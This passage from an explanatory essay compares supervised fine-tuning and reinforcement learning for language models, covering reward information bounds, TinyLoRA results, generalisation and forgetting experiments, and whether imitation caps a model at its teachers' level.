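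Swamy and colleagues then tested the two approaches on summarising Reddit posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm (DPO) for both. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The online version did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries. When the researchers reduced the amount of preference data, its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version hardly helped, which counts against the idea that its advantage comes simply from more examples.

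Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is a simpler skill than writing one, so a network can learn it from fewer comparisons. RL then only has to search the models that would be best by some simple standard, while offline training searches all of them. They illustrate this with a maze. A network can learn to check a route from just some examples of paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to learn to walk the maze from anywhere, it needs examples that show which way to turn in every cell.

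Two kinds of evidence support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the language model chose between summaries almost as well as one of equal size, as one would expect if checking is simple. If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should also disappear when checking is as hard as generating. With two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, online training gained at most about one percentage point. It gained nothing when Swamy and colleagues replaced human preferences with a score for overlap with a reference summary. A checker would need the reference text to compute that score, and anyone who had the text could write it out.

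These are good tests because the predictions could easily have failed. But they come from one kind of task and from small models, and the two modified tasks differ from ordinary summarising in other ways. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers some support from creative writing. Qwen models picked stories from their own drafts that were better than their average draft, and the larger of two models gained more from picking. Using the model's judgement as a reward also improved its writing. The gain from picking grew with the number of drafts, but that would happen with any judge somewhat better than chance.

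A good checker helps little if the model produces no good answers for it to reward. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a set of tasks in which a model diagnoses failures in AI training runs and a program awards partial credit. SFT on 1,200 demonstrations brought the score on the hard tasks to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO on the base model raised it from 0.311 to 0.314. A run that short shows little about what RL could eventually do, but 60 steps of GRPO after SFT added only 0.22 points out of 100 on familiar tasks, which could be chance, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were identical in every sample, so the program had few differences to reward.

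When SFT is written as a policy gradient, it treats the demonstration as if the model had sampled it. In these tasks, the demonstration supplied a success that the model would rarely have sampled. Gan and colleagues combined the two sources by scoring demonstrations and the model's own responses in the same group of eight. Training with two demonstrations and six of the model's own responses gave an average of 45.6 on three mathematics tests, compared with 30.8 for eight of its own responses and 24.8 for eight demonstrations. The last score is probably so low because the update depends on differences within the group, and there are almost none when every response is good.

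### Three hybrids

Some methods combine parts of SFT and RL, and it is worth running them through the tests from earlier.

| | Update | Source of the text | Feedback | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered own samples | SFT loss | The model | Correct responses, with failures discarded | The starting model restricted to correct answers |
| On-policy distillation | Matches a teacher's probabilities | The model | The teacher's probability for each token | A copy of the teacher |
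| RL on next-token prediction | Policy gradient | A corpus, plus the model's guesses | Whether a guess matched the corpus | Always guesses the commonest next token |

In the simplest hybrid, the model answers each question many times, a program discards the wrong answers, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Suppose answers B and C are both right, and the model starts out giving them with probabilities 0.25 and 0.05. Five sixths of the remaining answers are then B and one sixth are C, and a model that fits this data perfectly will answer in the same proportions. RL with a very weak KL penalty has the same optimum. For a single question, SFT on filtered samples and RL therefore have the same target, although SFT uses the pre-training loss and RL uses a reward.

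The two kinds of training still differ in practice. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that without negative examples, the model stays close to the model that wrote the samples, which limits progress until someone draws new ones. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning. *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of old and fresh samples suggests that using old samples causes part of the gap. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* also finds an advantage for methods that sample from the current model and make some of its responses less likely.

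Sampling from the model does not by itself turn imitation into RL. SPIN, for example, treats the demonstration as the preferred response and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of SPIN has, on average, the same gradient as plain SFT, because lowering the probability of all the model's samples equally, whatever their quality, has no net effect. The samples change the average gradient only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

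In on-policy distillation, that distinction comes from a teacher model T. The student model S writes a response y, and training lowers the average of log π_S(y) − log π_T(y), which is the KL divergence from student to teacher. Lowering it is equivalent to maximizing an RL objective in which the reward is the teacher's log-probability, plus a bonus for keeping the student's responses varied.

Suppose the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the student starts from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The student's responses then receive rewards of ln(0.2/0.70) = −1.25 for A, −0.22 for B and +2.48 for C. If C is the correct answer, a group of samples containing only As and Bs would provide no learning signal under a right-or-wrong reward, but here A still receives a lower reward than B because the student overrates it more. The method belongs with RL in that the student generates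 the text it trains on, but its optimum is imitation, because the ideal student matches the teacher's probabilities and so is wrong 40 per cent of the time, as the teacher is.

Developers can also apply RL to next-token prediction itself, giving the model a reward of 1 when its guess matches the next token of an ordinary text. The optimum then differs from that of next-token training, even though the task and the corpus are the same. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", the corpus has "mat" 40 per cent of the time and "floor" 30 per cent. The best next-token predictor gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. The model with the highest expected reward always guesses "mat", so its next-token loss is infinite whenever the text has "floor".

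The reward can instead be the log-probability that the model gave to the true token. If the model does nothing but predict, this is ordinary pre-training under another name. The situation changes if the model first writes some reasoning z and then predicts the token x. The gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x\mid z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x\mid z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x\mid z)\big]$$

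The first term is a policy gradient that makes reasoning more likely when it led to a good prediction, and the second is next-token training on x. Both come from the single aim of predicting the corpus well. The policy gradient appears because the corpus contains the next token but not the reasoning that would help predict it.

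## How much each signal carries and what it alters in the network

How much information a training signal carries is a poor guide to how much it changes what a model can do. RL often gives one score for thousands of tokens, while pre-training gives a target for each token. Several writers count this information correctly, but the count does not support their conclusion that RL cannot teach a model much.

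### Counting bits

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a right-or-wrong score for one response carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.29 when p is 0.05 and about 0.01 when p is 0.001, because a score that nearly always comes out the same way is rarely a surprise. A demonstration carries minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the earlier example, where the model gives the right answer C a probability of 0.05, a transcript containing C carries 4.3 bits, about fifteen times as much as the score for one sampled answer.

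The gap grows with the length of the response. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) puts a language model's usual loss at around 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token demonstration carries about 1,000 bits, or a few hundred if it closely resembles what the model would have written anyway. The score for a 1,000-token response carries at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by Toby Ord, makes the same comparison for leading models. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, compared with less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for RL on long reasoning and less than 1 bit per million tokens for the longest agent tasks.

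Thinking Machines Lab also derives the limit formally. In a policy-gradient update, the gradient of the log-probability depends only on the model and the text, so only the advantage can carry information about the reward function R:

$$I(\text{update};R)\le H(\text{advantage})$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about one quantity from another. If the advantage can take only a few values, the update carries only a few bits of information about R, however large the network is.

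The bound applies to policy-gradient training that gives one score at the end of each attempt. Partial credit raises it, and on-policy distillation avoids it by giving a target for every token. Thinking Machines Lab says that RL methods that also train a model to predict its environment could extract far more information from each attempt.

### Thirteen parameters

If RL supplies so little information, a very small change to the network should be able to hold it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a compact correction to each weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the smallest correction, of rank 1, is the product of two lists of 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

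Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with RL on two sets of mathematics problems. Rank-1 LoRA, with about 3 million trainable parameters, reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion. On one of the sets, the model wrote 32 responses to each of roughly 10,000 problems, so the scores carried at most 320,000 bits, one per response. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold nearly twenty times that amount. In SFT on two large datasets, by contrast, low-rank adapters matched full training only until they ran out of capacity.

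The same group repeated the RL comparison with a Qwen model on harder problems. Adapters of every size again progressed almost identically to full training, and both kinds of run produced longer reasoning with backtracking and self-checking. By the group's count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million responses, and therefore at most 5.3 million bits. The group predicts that LoRA could reproduce that model's results.

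In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which fixes a set of random corrections in advance and trains only how much of each to apply, sharing those amounts across the network. Thirteen of these amounts take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using either GRPO, a form of RL, or SFT. Before this training, the model scored 76 per cent. With 13 parameters, RL raised the score to 91 per cent and SFT to 83. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95 and 84. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

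Part of the 15-point gain probably has little to do with reasoning, because in a second comparison the same untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. That comparison, which used harder training problems, gives better evidence:

| Parameters trained with RL | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
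| 196 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training just 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole network, and training 196 produced 87 per cent. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's pre-training included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

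The comparison with SFT is confounded because the SFT runs used the dataset's answers, while the RL runs used the model's own responses. The two therefore differed in the source of the text as well as in the signal. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Training 13 parameters by SFT on the model's own correct solutions would separate the effect of the text's source from that of the signal.

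### From few bits to little ability

Zhao (2026) argues in *Why Code, Why Now* that the information in a task's feedback is the main limit on what a model can learn from the task. On this view, supervised learning on code has progressed more reliably than RL because it gives a target at every token, whereas a failed test does not show where the program went wrong. Zhao accepts that RL has produced strong results in code and mathematics, but attributes them to the supervised training it builds on.

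That dependence doesn't mean that RL adds little. Choosing one of a million programs stored on a computer takes 20 bits, however long the programs are. Similarly, the 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' update were enough to change how a model with billions of parameters worked through competition problems. *Bits That Count* measures the information that models absorb in training and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less of it than teaching a model to perform comparably. If RL brings out abilities that pre-training encoded, we would therefore expect it to need only a small number of bits.

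The bound limits what an update can convey about the reward function, and it doesn't measure how hard the task is. Often there is little to convey, even when the task is hard. For example, a proof checker can be a fairly short program, but finding proofs that pass it is difficult. During RL, the score sets only the size and sign of each update. The text that the model wrote determines the direction, which has as many components as the network has weights. A bit count therefore doesn't rule out that, through repeated attempts and scores, the model builds up a skill it lacked at the start.

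*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that RL works because every bit of a reward concerns whether the task succeeds, whereas most of the information in a next-token loss concerns wording that doesn't affect success. The essay still predicts that RL will fail where the required change is large, as in learning a language from scratch. It describes mid-training as a way to reduce the change that RL has to make.

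RL's gradients also push on irrelevant wording, and as Morris and colleagues recognise, these pushes cancel only over many samples. The essay's claim that the gradients point only towards success is therefore too strong.

Suppose a model opens half of its solutions with "First" and half with "Let's", and the choice has no effect on the answer. Its correct solutions will contain the two openings equally often, so on average neither RL nor SFT on those solutions changes how often it uses each one. But if an outside author always writes "First", SFT on that author's solutions initially pushes the logit for "First" up by 0.5 every time. The push towards irrelevant wording comes from training on someone else's text, not from the lack of a reward. The essay reports that SFT on a model's own successes does worse than RL, but the average push on irrelevant tokens cannot explain this, because it is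 zero for both methods. Stale samples, noisier updates and the absence of negative examples are likelier causes.

### RL's share of the compute

Developers sometimes describe RL by its share of training compute, which some argue overstates how much RL shapes the model. Suppose RL and pre-training each used half the compute, and each RL response was 10,000 tokens long and received one score. If processing a token took the same compute in both stages, pre-training would supply 10,000 targets for every RL score. RL would need 99.99 per cent of the compute to supply as many scores as pre-training supplied targets. Its share would have to be even higher in practice, because generating a token takes more compute than reading one.

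This is a fair warning against treating compute as a measure of information. But a count of targets is also a flawed measure of influence, because it gives the exact wording of a hasty web comment as much weight as the success of a week's work. Ord concedes this and adds that the bit counts are only upper limits on what a model could learn.

A second reply is that the balance shifts as developers spend more on RL, though how far it can shift is disputed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer questions. He argues that RL compute was able to grow so quickly only because it started from a very low base, and that further increases on this scale would soon become impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*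 (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

Using more compute for RL also doesn't necessarily produce more scores. If developers use ten times as much compute but give the model tasks ten times as long, they get about the same number of right-or-wrong scores. To get more information, they would have to add tasks or score intermediate progress.

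Ord argues that RL has nevertheless worked well because a shortage of bits limits breadth more than depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games through RL, but learning one Atari game usually hindered learning another. Pre-training, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that nobody had specifically aimed for. Ord therefore expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as RL makes up more of their training. Ord is comparing RL with pre-training, whereas most experiments on how well training carries over to new situations have compared RL with SFT. At first, they seemed to favour RL.

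### Memorising and generalising

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained this change. Models trained further with RL coped better with the new rule, while models trained further with SFT seemed to have memorised the old one. The same pattern appeared in navigation tasks and when the images changed. RL still needed a first round of SFT to stabilise the model's output format.

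*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure and traced it to the training prompts. The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When a prompt renamed the moves from "up, down, left, right" to numbers or letters, SFT models' success rate fell to zero. The models could still solve the puzzles. When the test showed the new names but scored answers by the old ones, a Qwen model succeeded 93 per cent of the time. It had learned to ignore the instructions because they were identical in every training example.

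Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions during training, and in some runs used demonstrations with written-out reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed as letters | Larger grid, two boxes | Card game, as trained | Cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 |
| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 9 | 78 | 7 |
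| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 97 | 40 | 96 | 89 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90 | 76 | 10 | 93 | 80 |

Training on varied prompts, with the ordinary SFT loss and no reward, was enough to fix the problem with renamed moves. For harder puzzles and unfamiliar card values, the demonstrations also had to include reasoning. With both varied prompts and reasoning, SFT did better than RL on nearly every test, though on five-card games a Llama model scored 37 per cent with RL and 23 per cent with SFT.

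Three things in the comparison favour SFT. The reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that had already been through RL on the same tasks, with its wrong answers removed, so the SFT models benefited indirectly from a reward. The RL runs were sometimes weak even on the training task, where the Llama model solved only 43 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles. Lin and colleagues also used test scores to help choose which saved version of each model to report. None of this affects the result for renamed moves, which shows that the loss formula did not cause that failure.

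Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, attribute the original finding to when the models were tested. They tested models throughout SFT instead of only at the end. Performance under the changed card rule peaked early and then fell, although the loss on ordinary test questions kept improving. RL applied after SFT recovered much of the lost performance but rarely exceeded the early peak. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, report that a Llama model solved 17.5 per cent of games under the changed rule at the peak, 9.0 per cent at the end of SFT and 15.4 per cent after RL.

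A broader test gave a similar result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on six benchmarks outside its mathematical training peaked at 55.3 during SFT, fell to 51.1 by the end of SFT and rose to 54.6 after RL. The comparison unfairly favors the SFT peak, because the researchers identified it using the same scores they were comparing. A developer watching the usual loss would not have known when to stop, so RL could still be useful in practice even if it only reversed this decline.

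RL also repaired the damage only from a limited range of starting points. In the Llama card-game runs, it worked when the SFT model already solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the ordinary games, the range in which a right-or-wrong score carries between 0.7 and 1 bit. Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to reward balance, because the updates are stable only when positive and negative rewards are fairly even.

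These experiments undermine the general claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in models that handle images and text, but proposes to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. The evidence better supports the conclusion that training for too long on narrow demonstrations teaches a model narrow behaviour.

### Forgetting

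Training on a new task can also damage unrelated abilities. Huan and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lin and colleagues, found that RL on mathematics tended to improve models in other subjects, while SFT on mathematics often made them worse at tasks that did not involve reasoning. The RL models also stayed closer to the base model.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by the KL divergence from the original model. The paper's explanation is that many different sets of probabilities would solve the task equally well, and RL tends towards one close to the starting model because it can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. SFT moves the model towards the demonstrations, however far they are from its original outputs.

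The three-answer example, with starting probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C, shows the size of the effect. Suppose B and C are both correct, so any model that never answers A gets full marks. The closest such model to the starting model keeps B five times as likely as C, and its KL divergence from the starting model is −ln 0.30, or 1.20 nats. A model that always answers B is 1.39 nats away. If the transcripts contain only C, perfect SFT produces a model that always answers C, which is 3.00 nats away.

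If C were the only correct answer, RL and SFT would have to end at the same distance. Real tasks usually allow many correct answers with different wording, so the choice among them matters more as responses get longer.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the reduction in forgetting comes from the reward or from the source of the training text. They compared methods that train on the model's own outputs with methods that use a fixed dataset, and each group included methods with and without a penalty for bad responses. Models trained on their own outputs forgot less, with or without the penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They found that training on the model's own data explained the reduced forgetting better than the KL penalty or the way of calculating advantages did.

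Lin and colleagues' experiments add some support. They kept the fixed demonstrations but penalised SFT for moving the weights away from their original values. With a strong penalty, a Llama model's success with renamed Sokoban moves rose from zero to between 48 and 67 per cent, without any reward or sampling, but its success on the ordinary puzzles fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Staying close to the starting model evidently preserves something useful, but the penalty also prevents some of the learning the developer wants.

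The reduced forgetting therefore comes mainly from training on the model's own outputs. Something still has to select the good outputs, but a filter before SFT can do that as well as an RL reward can.

### Changes inside the network

Researchers have also compared how SFT and RL change the weights. Any weight matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch, and the singular vectors are the directions of the axes. Jin and colleagues found that neither SFT nor RL changed the singular values by more than about 0.005. Restoring the original singular values barely affected performance, but restoring the original singular vectors did affect it, especially in the Llama model. There, it reversed some of the forgetting caused by SFT but also reduced performance on the trained task.

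In an earlier paper, the same group found that SFT and RL rotated the singular vectors by almost the same amount. This is evidence against the idea that a reward reorganises the network in a special way. But rotations of the same size can be in different directions, and when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their vectors a long way. The similar amounts of rotation therefore don't show that the models learned the same things from SFT and RL.

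A finer measure uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Google's small model Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. In a late layer, the similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning was only 0.56 for 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.71 for 2,000 mathematics examples.

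Some of the altered features had no apparent connection to the training task. SFT can thus change many of a model's features while barely changing its overall activations. The drop may exaggerate the change, because the autoencoder was trained on the original model and a small shift in an activation can carry it across a threshold and switch a feature on or off. Chopra did not train a model with RL, so the experiment does not show whether RL would have changed fewer features.

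The clearest reported difference is in how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL altered only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights and left the rest effectively unchanged, while SFT altered far more. This differs from Morris and colleagues' result, in which there were only 13 parameters but each adjusted weights throughout the network. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces, which is also the best explanation for the reduced forgetting.

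Step size may contribute too. Lin and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate for RL one tenth of their rate for SFT. Developers usually store weights to only two or three significant digits, so a weight that moves by less than the rounding error appears unchanged.

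## Whether imitation limits a model to the level of its examples

If reinforcement learning mostly keeps a model close to what it already writes, it matters how good that writing can be. Some critics argue that pre-training limits a model to the level of the people whose text it predicts, while a reward can keep rising past anything a person has done. Boris the Brave supports the second claim, saying that RL depends less on training data quality and can train models to superhuman levels.

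*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves one version of the limit for a corpus in which several experts are equally likely to have answered any given question. A model that fits this corpus perfectly gives each answer its average probability across the experts. If answers are sampled from those probabilities unchanged, the model's average score equals the average of the experts' scores, so at least one expert does as well or better. Without the assumptions of equal likelihood and unchanged sampling, a model can sometimes outscore every expert.

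### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (RL) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks imitation has a worse problem than limiting a model to the level of its examples. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas a model of the world has to predict what will happen. Sutton also denied that predicting tokens is a goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, no response is right or wrong, but in RL the right action is the one that brings reward.

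Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a starting point from which it can learn by experience. Sutton rejected even this, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth and that text prediction has no truth to compare that belief with.

In a later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that imitation is a kind of RL, with episodes one token long and a reward for predicting the true token. But that reward still measures the model against what a person wrote. Patel's better reply is that RL has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which tests them against correct answers. Nobody could have trained such a model by RL from scratch, because it needed some knowledge from human text before it could get any answers right.

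DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by reinforcement learning, while AlphaZero used no human games. Both became superhuman, and AlphaZero was the stronger player. Learning from human games therefore didn't limit AlphaGo to human level, but it wasn't necessary either. Starting without human examples is easier in Go than in writing proofs, because even a game of random moves has a winner, while random text almost never contains a proof.

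Patel concedes to Sutton that language models do not keep learning once people are using them, that they need far more data than a person does, and that they depend on a limited supply of human text. He also concedes that people set even the tasks in RLVR. But Sutton's distinction between what a person would say and what will happen is less sharp than it sounds, because people often write down what happened.

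### Predicting a text and writing it

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists numbers with their two prime factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". The writer could have chosen the primes and multiplied them, but a model reads 8,633 first, so it has to factor the number to predict the rest.

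*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a less artificial example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case notes on patients with a new disease they don't understand. The doctors only have to record that a patient with a cough later developed a fever, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever.

A good enough predictor of the case notes would write more accurate forecasts than the doctors could, because the disease determined what came next. What comes next in an essay depends on the author's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their errors and perform them. She may be cleverer than the person she plays, but her performance will not show it. The most likely continuation of an essay full of bad arithmetic is more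 bad arithmetic, even if the model can do the sums. Something else, such as a different prompt, a curated transcript or a reward, has to make the model use abilities the author lacks.

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", arguing that brains also try to predict their sensory input and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that a model can't become smarter than the text it imitates. Another commenter saw no reason to expect a network of realistic size to predict so well. This objection fairly limits the argument, which shows that the loss still rewards improvement beyond human level, but not that any particular network will improve that far. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models will not learn to factor large numbers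 this way.

### A model that beat its teachers at chess

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can outperform the players it imitates. They trained three small transformers to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. The training games came only from players rated up to 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for the third. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

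The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 surpassed those players only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before a program samples from them. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while near zero the program almost always picks the most probable token. At 0.001, both models played at a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

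Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each 10 per cent of the time. A model that matches the players also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 raises this to 73 per cent, and near zero it almost always finds the best move.

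The vote can't correct a mistake that most of the players share. In the earlier example, where 70 per cent of the answers in a corpus are wrong in the same way, a low temperature makes the model wrong nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues think a lack of variety also explains why the third model failed to improve on its players. In common positions, the players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. They also caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

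In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the averaging result with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer.

Abreu and colleagues describe other ways a model can outperform all of its sources without needing a reward. If people write mostly about what they know, the text on each subject comes mainly from those who get it right, so a model can learn each subject from them. A model can also combine facts from different sources, which, unlike averaging, gives an answer that none of them had. If one writer knows which town someone was born in, and another knows which country the town is in, the model may be able to name the country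 of birth.

### Errors that compound

A model that predicts human text well still has to continue its own text when people use it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that this can make errors compound. If a system that learns to copy an expert makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting alone. A single mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the system has no example to follow.

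For example, suppose ε is 0.001 and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The average number of wrong steps is then about 4.9 in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post attributes a similar argument about language models to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If ChatGPT wrongly writes that a player has captured the queen, its later analysis will assume that the capture happened, and the errors will accumulate. Another commenter replied that people make such slips too, then notice and correct them. A model can do the same if it has learned how.

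The quadratic growth is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that a system trained with the log-probability loss, as language models are, may need no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. Their result requires the total reward to stay within a fixed range. It also requires the set of possible models to stay simple enough, which is easier when the same weights handle every step, as they do in a language model. Finally, it assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, which no real network can do for all human writing.

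Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop that last assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Next-token training can then produce a model whose error exceeds the lowest the network could achieve by a factor that grows with the length of the text. In the worst case, this happens with any loss that sums a separate penalty for each token.

Training on the model's own outputs addresses the cause of the problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner then trains on these labels along with the earlier data. Its mistakes grow only in proportion to the number of steps, T, if the expert could recover from any single mistake with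 limited further loss.

On-policy distillation is similar, but uses a teacher model's probabilities in place of the expert's labels. In RL, the model also encounters its own mistakes, but has to learn to recover from them by trial and error. Rohatgi and colleagues' lower bound still applies to methods such as DAgger that penalise each step separately, but not to RL with a single score for the whole response.

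### Mistaking an action for evidence

A perfect copy of the expert's behaviour would not suffer from compounding errors, but it could still mistake its own actions for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of these choices, without the information behind them, learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize.

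When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty. The true probability is one half. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not. In the notation of causal inference,

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12$$

where a is the choice of box and do(a) means that someone made the choice without knowing where the prize was.

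The same confusion can make a model ignore bad results. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should reduce the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double.

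In one simulated run, a model that mistakenly treated its own choices as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. Two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. When the model learned only from the payouts, all three runs came to favour machine 1.

The user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, but an ordinary language model processes both the same way. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may continue as if the sentence came from someone who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the rest of the conversation already reveals what an expert would know. Where it doesn't, a larger network or more recordings of experts will not solve the problem.

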